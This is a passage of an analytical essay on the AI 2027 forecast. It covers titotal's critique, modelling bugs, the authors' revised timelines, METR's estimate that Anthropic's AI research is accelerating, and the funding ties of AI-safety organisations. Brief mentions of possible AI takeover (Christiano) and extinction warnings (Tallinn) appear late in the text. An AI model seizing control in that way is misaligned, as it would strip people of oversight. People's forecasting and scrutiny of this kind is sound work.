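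This answers the nanosecond example well, but the date still depends on how quickly the doublings shorten. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, or after 30 months if each took 15 per cent less. The April model fixed the figure at 10 per cent in every run, without allowing for uncertainty. Lifland added a range in an update the next month.

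The missing figure cannot be derived from METR's data. When titotal fitted two curves to the 11 points then available, both matched the past data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and agreed that the recent speed-up in the data was weak evidence.

The argument for faster-than-exponential growth is instead about where the trend must end. An AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, because no task that people can do is too long for it. To reach an infinite horizon with finite effort, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. METR had made the same argument when it introduced the measure. The team also thinks that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do, since they all require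 planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at these skills should therefore improve at many long tasks together. The team now believes it should have given faster-than-exponential growth a probability of more than 45 per cent.

The argument is persuasive about the end of the curve, but not about the years before a superhuman coder, because growth could stay nearly exponential until after that point. titotal is sceptical even of the claim about long tasks, because AI learns from examples and far more tutorials exist for a week's work than for a year's. In a later exchange, titotal also asked about the end of the curve, where the horizon would rise from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. A company could hardly add enough chips, data or staff in that time to explain the jump.

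### The wrong graph and the bug

titotal also discovered that a graph on the *AI 2027* site did not come from the model. Its caption gave 15 per cent as the reduction for each doubling, while the model used 10 per cent, and it showed the newest AI with a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared versions of it and cited new test results as weak support for the prediction. The team later found a more serious mistake in the curve, which applied the 15 per cent reduction to doublings of the horizon's logarithm rather than of the horizon itself.

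The AI Futures Project apologised, but pointed out that the published curve rose faster during 2025 than a typical run of the model, so new results would have looked even better against the real model. That is fair, but people who used the graph to test the forecast were comparing results with a curve that differed from the model's.

Another error made the forecast itself too early. The simulation estimated how much AI would speed up research between 2025, when the multiplier was 1.1, and the arrival of a superhuman coder, when Lifland put it at 8.5 in this model. At the halfway point, Lifland intended a multiplier of 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. titotal noticed the problem by running the model backwards, which implied that AI progress was 66 per cent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic thought AI tools had sped up software research by only 3 to 30 per cent. Fixing the bug made the median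 forecast about nine months later.

For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which suggested that AI would match the best human in 2026, but the simulation never used the result. Instead, each forecaster entered a separate range of dates. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the word because a table did list the ranges. The authors agreed that they should have explained this better.

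The team paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. With all the corrections, Lifland's median under the first method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, or from 28 to 55 months after publication. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to 30. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a replacement model, which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had.

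titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. Lifland answered that people cannot avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who spends years on a law degree is betting that AI will not soon make it worthless, whether or not they have thought about AI. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of titotal's technical case but finds the wider conclusions overconfident. A 30 per cent chance is certainly enough to plan for. It does not justify treating 2027 as the expected date, and the corrections show how little weight the original median could bear.

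### What inside experience contributed

The AI 2027 site lists "experience at OpenAI" as one of the story's sources, along with trends, war games, expert feedback and earlier forecasts. Little of that experience is visible in the calculation of when a superhuman coder will arrive. The time horizons and RE-Bench scores came from METR's published work, and the estimates of falling costs came mostly from public prices and benchmarks. The forecasters used their own judgement to set the shape of the curve, the time horizon a superhuman coder needs and the size of most of the gaps.

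An insider could perhaps have helped most by estimating the delay between finishing a model and releasing it. Lifland and Jurkovic instead cited a rumour about GPT-4 and an announcement video for Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. They argued that shorter delays were a reason to expect faster growth, but withdrew the argument after titotal showed that shorter delays were, if anything, a reason to expect slower growth. Kokotajlo may have known more about such delays at OpenAI than he was free to publish.

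Knowledge from inside AI companies mattered more in estimating what would follow a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe how teams share chips and test ideas on small models before large ones, and they drew on conversations with company researchers and a survey of eight friends. People who have worked in these teams are well placed to estimate the value of good judgement there. But the eight were not a random sample, and nobody has worked with a superhuman researcher. Their answers concerned differences between people, and Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated from them far beyond the human range.

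Kokotajlo's original choice of 2027 is harder to trace. He says he based it on a rough early model and on arguments about how much AI would gain from more training on long tasks, a subject a former OpenAI researcher might know more about than the public. Outsiders cannot tell how much he relied on things he had seen at the company and could not publish.

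## How the forecasts have turned out

Kokotajlo's past predictions are easier to check than his sources. His record begins with "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario covering 2022 to 2026 that he posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote it by describing the most plausible next year and then asking what would follow, much the same method he and his co-authors later used for *AI 2027*.

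### The 2021 essay

Kokotajlo expected companies to turn text predictors into chatbots, train the chatbots to write "notes to self" before answering, and then link several copies to check one another's work. Chatbots, reasoning models and agents arrived in roughly that order. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with him and found other successes. He had predicted that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to recoup their training costs, and that AI assistants would take off in 2026. He also predicted the American fight with China over chips, though he put it in 2024 instead of 2022.

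His worst misses concerned politics and chip manufacturing. He thought AI propaganda would drive liberals and conservatives onto separate sets of online services, and he told Collier that he had "basically missed this". He expected new chip plants to ease the chip shortage by 2024, but the shortage got worse. He also thought companies would make agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead. He was too cautious in predicting that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026, as the true number is higher.

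In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader picked 35 predictions for the first three years and graded each one.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Nineteen of 35 is a good score for a story, since every added detail is another chance to be wrong. All the predictions that failed outright were at least speculative when Kokotajlo made them. But the reader spent only about an hour grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Kokotajlo's co-author Lifland. Some of the predictions, such as "the hype is building", were hard to get wrong. Graders can also disagree about the same prediction. The reader thought Kokotajlo's prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models was among his most impressive, while Collier pointed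 out that companies had trained some.

Kokotajlo wrote the essay before he joined OpenAI in 2022, so working there cannot explain its accuracy. He told Collier that he had reasoned about the obvious next step for existing technology and had been rather lucky with the exact years. The best evidence that he can forecast AI therefore predates the job that made him a credible witness. He also warned that *AI 2027* is a harder forecast because it covers more technological revolutions in less time.

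### Revisions from December 2025 to August 2026

The AI Futures Project's newer forecasts focus on the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table gives each author's median forecast, the date by which they thought there was a 50% chance that an Automated Coder would exist.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
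|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Newspapers described the first of these forecasts, released with the project's new model, as a retreat from *AI 2027*. That description was fair because Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2028 when the scenario came out, and he now expected even automated coding, an earlier milestone, to take until late 2029.

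*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. It gave each measurable prediction a pace, with 100 per cent meaning that events matched the scenario's timeline and 50 per cent that they were taking twice as long. Overall, progress was running at about 65 per cent, although most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

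That average covers very uneven results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. AI's contribution to its own development grew at only 17 per cent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute this mostly to overestimating how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

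If progress continued at 65 per cent of the story's pace, AI would go from automated coding in late 2027 to superintelligence in mid-2029, rather than reaching both in 2027. The forecasters also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Two months later the forecasts moved the other way. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites new models that kept METR's time horizons growing quickly, the rapid spread of coding agents, and company researchers who stood by their early dates. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate, so about a third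 of his shift came from his impression of a single model.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the pace had risen to between 70 and 90 per cent by August. They admitted a clear miss on China. In the story, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of either. They said their biggest error was on public attention, which had not risen at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it. Their update came a month before Coxon's resignation put extinction in the headlines.

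### The coding-uplift formula

The August update also introduced a new way to date the Automated Coder. Nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would need, so Lifland and colleagues now prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. They therefore track the uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. If *u* is the uplift now, *T* the uplift at which coding is fully automated, and *d* the doubling time in months, the wait is

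*d* × log₂((*T* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings:

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months.

Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. His overall median was six months earlier, partly because in the full model the doublings get shorter as AI speeds up research. Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The present uplift and the doubling time affect the date much more.

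| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 33 months (May 2029) | 23 months (July 2028) |
| 2 | 21 months (May 2028) | 15 months (November 2027) |
| 4 | 13 months (September 2027) | 9 months (May 2027) |

Lifland and colleagues had evidence for every value in this table. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. The uplift minus 1 had therefore grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for researchers who thought growth was slower.

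The most dramatic inputs are employees' estimates of their own productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI was very unlikely to have been as useful to Anthropic as having everyone work four times as fast. In May, METR (2026) expressed similar doubts about another staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report. METR criticised the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

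A survey that METR (2026) published three days after that review points to slower growth. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. This means the uplift minus 1 doubles about every seven months, and the formula then gives January 2029. This is only a rough check because METR asked about value rather than coding speed. Still, reasonable inputs give dates two years apart.

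### METR's estimate and the November revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, put the August forecasts out of date within three months. METR found that progress had roughly doubled in speed, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. It compared growth since October 2025 with growth over the previous 19 months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

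When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested two reasons for the gap. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to messier work.

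Outsiders can check only part of the case because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) based a forecast on this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. METR's own figures give nearly the same result, since METR put progress at 1.9 times the historical rate and attributed 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7, to AI. By this measure the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect this large by November.

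All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define it as an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human researchers, even if those researchers were the best in the world. This was a very large change for Lifland, whose median in August for an Automated Coder, which should come first, had been January 2030. The authors also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

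They reached these dates by several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher expected |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
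| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since they rely heavily on Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it. An error in either would move several of the dates together. If the simple sum had started from METR's 1.4 instead of its 1.9, it would have given an AI speed-up of about 1.3. That would have been much closer to the 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the project had used in August, had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

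### Two replies to the estimate

Critics and supporters of the estimate disagree mainly about how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Progress comes from both training compute and better methods, so if compute grows as usual, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Improving methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so her final estimate is roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff had reported a figure of 12 times in informal polls.

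Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but later changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the polls counted emoji reactions on Slack. He calculates that even if AI made researchers only seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of them to losing its best models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI put a similar question to its own researchers. The median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the newest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3. That figure leaves out the help GPT-5.2 itself gives, so it understates the total benefit of AI, but it is still far below 12.

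Tadepalli's better argument is about the chips that researchers use for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the speed-up, but not experimental compute, and a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth of experimental compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI had raised the same dependence on chips as an objection to *AI 2027*. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic could still be progressing twice as fast, but AI would have caused less of the speed-up, which would depend on a supply of chips that AI cannot quickly increase.

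He also notes that METR studied the automation of AI research. Its work therefore provides no new evidence on whether superintelligence needs data from fields outside AI. This gap in the evidence weakens the forecast that AI will outperform experts by the end of 2027 more than it weakens the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between the two. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and thinks some people are overreacting, but he also thinks the update was overdue. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, so a forecaster could have made much of the update using public information.

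### The authors as their own graders

Most AI forecasters never return to their old predictions, so Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for publishing theirs in a spreadsheet with the results. But they choose the measures and their weights. In February they averaged by category, which gave a pace of 58 to 66 per cent. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75 per cent, and using the median would have given 84 per cent. They chose the least flattering method because they thought it was a better guide.

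The choice of baseline can affect the score as much as the weighting does. METR's time horizons were growing at 104 per cent of the pace expected from a typical run of the model behind *AI 2027*, but at only 66 per cent of the pace in the mistaken graph that the authors had originally published. In August the authors dropped old predictions from the score, including the mid-2025 benchmarks on which *AI 2027* had done badly. This may explain some of the improvement since February.

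An outside check was more favourable than the authors' first grading. According to *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), everything the story had scheduled for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. Five months of the story had taken about six months of real time, or roughly 83 per cent of the predicted pace, though these were the easiest predictions to verify.

AI's contribution to AI research shows how unstable such scores can be. In February it was running at 17 per cent of the story's pace, and by November the authors considered it five months ahead of schedule. AI did improve quickly in between, but neither figure is a measurement in the way that revenue is. The February figure depended on the authors' guess about early 2025, and the November one on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI.

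The forecasts will be harder to grade in future because the authors have changed what they are forecasting. Since August, their dates have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, some of them had tried to allow for slowdowns and others had not, so the April and August medians are not strictly comparable. If 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the authors could say that their assumption about speed did not hold, and they might be right, since OpenAI had already paused parts of its training in the summer. Readers could grade a separate forecast of what will happen, including any slowdowns, regardless of what companies and governments do.

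### Whether inside experience helps

Kokotajlo is the only former insider on the project's staff list, so his forecasts can be compared with those of Lifland and Halstead. In August, using the same model and much the same evidence, he expected an Automated Coder to arrive 14 months earlier than Halstead did and more than two years earlier than Lifland did. METR's estimate favours his forecast, if it holds up. However, a forecaster who expected everything early would also have looked good this autumn. At the start of the year, when progress was lagging behind the story, Lifland's later dates looked better. Lifland said in August that he was glad his 2025 forecast was later than the old model's.

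Comparing the forecasts with those of a wider group is also inconclusive. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which people forecast AI progress in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about that test. The respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, while *AI 2027* came within about 10 per cent for OpenAI alone. Someone who had worked at OpenAI might well understand its business better, but this comparison is weak evidence of that because it rests on one good revenue figure and the two forecasts covered different companies.

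Mowshowitz reports that METR's team, despite its continuing contact with AI companies, had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Afterwards, people with very different backgrounds moved their forecasts earlier. Christiano, a former insider, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed many insiders but is not one, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

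A fair test would compare the probabilities that recent leavers, people who left years ago, and outsiders with good forecasting records gave on identical questions before anyone knew the answers. Some questions should be about facts that companies hide, such as how long a finished model waits for release or how fast Anthropic's internal index will grow over the next six months. Others should be about Chinese policy or chip factories, where a former OpenAI employee has no obvious advantage. If inside experience helps, former employees should beat outsiders only on the first set, and their lead should shrink with time away from the company. Kokotajlo left in April 2024, so most of what he knew privately is probably public or obsolete by now, and any lasting advantage would have to come from understanding how such companies work.

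Nobody appears to have run this test. It would need dozens of questions, because a single predicted date for a Superhuman AI Researcher cannot distinguish a skilled forecaster from one who always predicts dates that are too early.

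## Who pays for the organisations

The founders' organisations depend mostly on donations, and some of the people behind the largest donations invested early in Anthropic. Those investments had become very valuable by November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Forecasters may keep predicting early dates out of conviction or because their donors like to hear them.

### Budgets and named donors

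The table lists publicly known sums for five of the organisations. The sums cover different dates and periods, so they are not annual budgets.

| Organisation | Sum | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $4.49 million by September 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund ($1.44 million); private donors ($3.05 million) |
| AVERI | $7.5 million by January 2026 | Eight named donors, plus staff of frontier developers |
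| METR | About $17 million, awarded in 2024 | The Audacious Project |
| ARC | $265,000 and $1.25 million, both in 2022 | Open Philanthropy; FTX Foundation |
| DAIR | $3.7 million at its launch in 2021 | Foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society |

In spring 2025 the AI Futures Project sought between $1.9 million and $4.7 million on Manifund, a public fundraising website for charities, to keep going until the end of 2026 and hire up to five people. The $2.8 million difference comes to $560,000 per hire for up to 20 months. The project reported that gifts had filled most of the gap by September. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme funded mostly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, had given about a third of the total and promised to match the next $500,000.

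Private donors had given twice as much as SFF. The group's website now lists its main sources as SFF and "a major individual donor", whom it does not name. Outsiders can therefore examine Tallinn's interests but not those of a donor who may have given as much. Some smaller donors are known, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 and made what he called a token donation.

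Kahn reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, toward the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. That target works out to about $464,000 per person per year, including rent, travel and all other costs. OpenAI's average employee received more than three times as much in stock alone in 2025. The $7.5 million would have paid for the full staff for about 14 months.

Its named donors are Coefficient Giving (the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), Halcyon Futures, Fathom, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the AI Underwriting Company, Craig Falls and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Kahn does not say how much each gave. Current and former employees of frontier developers, who Brundage said "know where the bodies are buried", also donated, though no executives did.

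METR's $17 million came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that the conference organiser TED brings together. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it computing credits and free use of their models.

The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave $1.25 million to Christiano's centre, ARC. The exchange collapsed in November 2022 after losing its customers' money. ARC said it would return the grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the legal position. FTX also had a stake in a frontier developer, having put about $500 million into Anthropic.

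The foundations that fund DAIR got their wealth from older industries. The Ford Foundation's money came from Henry Ford's car company, the MacArthur Foundation's from John D. MacArthur's insurance business, and Open Society's from George Soros's investment funds. Their endowments probably include some shares in Google or Nvidia, but their value does not depend on one AI company. The foundations do favour certain causes, mainly social justice, and Gebru's research on harm to marginalised communities fits these well. A reader who suspects Kokotajlo of telling donors what they already believe therefore has reason to ask the same about Gebru.

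### How SFF chooses its grants

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for simulation process. It recruits a panel of "recommenders" (six to twelve, according to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial online reference). Each recommender reads applications and estimates how much good an applicant would do with its first dollars, and how quickly the benefit of each extra dollar would shrink. A computer program then simulates the recommenders taking turns to give money, each time to the applicant they value most at that point. The panel discusses the results, revises its estimates and runs the simulation again. Tallinn and any other funders make the final decision.

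This differs from an ordinary committee. In a simplified case, two recommenders have $100,000 each, three charities each want $100,000, and the recommenders score each charity out of ten.

| Applicant | Recommender A | Recommender B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting group | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Technical laboratory | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| University course | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A committee that ranked applicants by average score would fund the course first. In the S-process, each recommender funds a favourite, so the forecasting group and the laboratory get the money and the course gets nothing. SFF intends this, because it would rather back a project that excites one recommender than one that everybody finds acceptable.

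The method suits unusual projects, such as a month-by-month story about the end of the world. But an SFF grant is weak evidence that a panel of experts endorsed the work, since one enthusiastic recommender may have been enough to secure it. Having recommenders between Tallinn and the grantees makes it harder for him to reward a particular conclusion, though they come largely from the same small community as the applicants. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes some of the most widely read commentary on these organisations, has served as a recommender.

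Longterm Wiki puts SFF's 2025 round at $34.33 million, with 86 per cent going to AI safety. If the AI Futures Project's $1.44 million came from that round, it was about 4 per cent of the total.

### Donors with stakes in Anthropic

Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was among the first people Dario Amodei asked for money in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026). He led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) puts his stake now at about $18 billion, which would be a little over 1 per cent of the company, but does not explain the estimate.

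Tallinn has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through SFF, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*. If his stake in Anthropic is worth $18 billion, a 1 per cent fall in the company's share price would reduce its value by $180 million, more than SFF has ever distributed.

Yet in an interview with the BBC in early December, Tallinn called for a halt to AI training, which would probably push the price down much further (Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He said that he expected "extinction in the next few years" unless people keep AI under control. He also said that AI was helping to build more AI, and that "that process needs to stop".

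I find it hard to read Tallinn's position as a defence of his shares, though he would be more convincing if he had sold them. He would let companies go on using their current models, so a moratorium would spare Anthropic the cost of training new ones and stop weaker rivals from catching up. That would be a good bargain for a company valued for its present sales, but investors who pay $1.5 trillion for Anthropic are paying mostly for growth, which a moratorium would threaten.

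Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion to charity since 2014 (Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Moskovitz helped get Anthropic started and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman would not tell the New York Times which nonprofit, according to the opening of the newspaper's article, reproduced in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Moskovitz told the newspaper that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down".

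The transfer means that Moskovitz and Tuna will not get richer if Anthropic thrives. A conflict of interest remains, because the nonprofit can give away more if the shares go up. If that money eventually pays for AI safety work, the people doing it will benefit from the success of a company they are supposed to watch. There are also personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

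The AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that funds AVERI, has a different kind of interest. It writes standards for AI systems, and Brundage told Kahn that it supports auditing as a way to check compliance with them. The company stands to gain if audits become normal, whatever the auditors find, so its money is unlikely to make AVERI gentler on OpenAI or Anthropic. But the money might encourage AVERI to focus on risks that an insurer can price, such as faulty products, more than on the risk of human extinction.

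### What Anthropic's share sale has produced

Reports of the sale give four different totals, all correct, depending on whether they include two additional purchases. The banks running the sale had an option to buy extra shares, which they later used in full, and seven companies bought stock privately at the same $83 price.

| Amount raised | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $81.3 billion | The 980 million shares in the original public offering |
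| $93.5 billion | The offering plus the banks' extra 147 million shares |
| $107.3 billion | The original offering plus $26 billion from the private buyers |
| $119.5 billion | Everything |

The valuations also conflict. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*, gives $1.5 trillion, while Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, gives $1.6 trillion two days later. Both are "fully diluted" figures, meaning that they count shares the company has promised as well as those it has issued. Anthropic had about 16.9 billion shares on that basis at the end of June, and the sale created 1.4 billion more. The rest is multiplication:

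18.35 billion × $83.00 ≈ $1.52 trillion at the offer price

18.35 billion × $88.91 ≈ $1.63 trillion at the end of the first week.

Very little of the money raised in the offering went to people who might donate it. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion, and existing shareholders received just under $2 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Dina reports that early staff sold $25 billion of stock, so they must have sold most of it outside the offering. But Pollard found that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

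Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, separates what Anthropic and its people have actually committed from what they have said they intend.

| Source of gifts | Value | Share price used | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $87.64 | The company has moved the shares into a fund that it owns; no timetable for grants |
| Shares pledged by staff | $23 billion (estimate) | About $95 | Mostly under restrictions until spring 2027 |
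| Anthropic's match for staff pledges | $53 billion (estimate) | About $95 | Follows the staff pledges |
| Seven co-founders' promise of 80 per cent of their shares | $112 billion | $83 | Not legally binding; restrictions last up to a year |

TechCrunch estimated the first three at $156 billion when the shares traded around $95. By 23 November the estimate had dropped by $12 billion because the share price fell, although nobody had broken a promise. Even staff shares that reach a donor-advised fund, from which a donor recommends gifts to charities over time, may stay there for years because the law requires no annual payout.

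The gifts already under way are much smaller and mostly have nothing to do with AI risk. Anthropic has promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and similar causes. It has also committed $200 million to research on AI and jobs and $150 million to a fellowship that places workers in nonprofits. Another $40 million went to an advocacy group, but that is political spending rather than charity.

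Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this figure is a projection, which depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. OpenAI has not yet done so.

Even a small fraction of this would transform organisations the size of the founders'. If 1 per cent of the $144 billion that remained on 23 November went to groups that study AI risk, they would share $1.44 billion, a thousand times what SFF gave the AI Futures Project in 2025. A director planning next year's hiring could start wondering which donors to avoid offending before receiving any of it.

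Anthropic's match could also blur the line between gifts from staff and gifts from the company. Anthropic adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. If an employee with the higher match pledged $100,000 of stock and later directed the full $400,000 to AVERI, AVERI might record the gift as coming from an individual, though three-quarters of it would have come from Anthropic, a company AVERI wants auditors to examine.

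### How money could bend the message

Even if a funder gives no instructions, its money could affect which subjects an organisation studies, how severely it treats a particular company, or who gets to run an organisation at all.

Donors do offer opinions about subjects and staffing. Austin Chen approved the AI Futures Project's appeal for Manifund and gave some money himself. On the appeal's page, he suggested that the group needed people who could produce material for a wide audience more than it needed another researcher. Nanda wrote that he would be more optimistic if it hired someone with policy or lobbying experience. The group was free to ignore this advice. It had told donors that they were backing the team and its general line of work, with no say over particular projects. Donors who give on those terms have little control until the group asks for another grant.

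Favouring a donor's company would be more serious. The reckless company in *AI 2027* is called OpenBrain, which sounds more like OpenAI than Anthropic. The choice is better explained by OpenAI's position as the best-known developer in April 2025, and by Kokotajlo's having left it a year earlier because he distrusted its leaders, than by favouritism towards Anthropic. If he still owns his OpenAI shares, he also had a financial reason to spare the company that he seems to have mocked.

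The timing of the group's November forecast looks worse at first, because Anthropic began marketing its shares to investors the same day. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced that they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Their forecast relied heavily on data about Anthropic's progress. A forecast that Anthropic's technology may soon outdo the best human researchers is very good publicity for anyone selling Anthropic shares, and SFF's main donor owns a great many.

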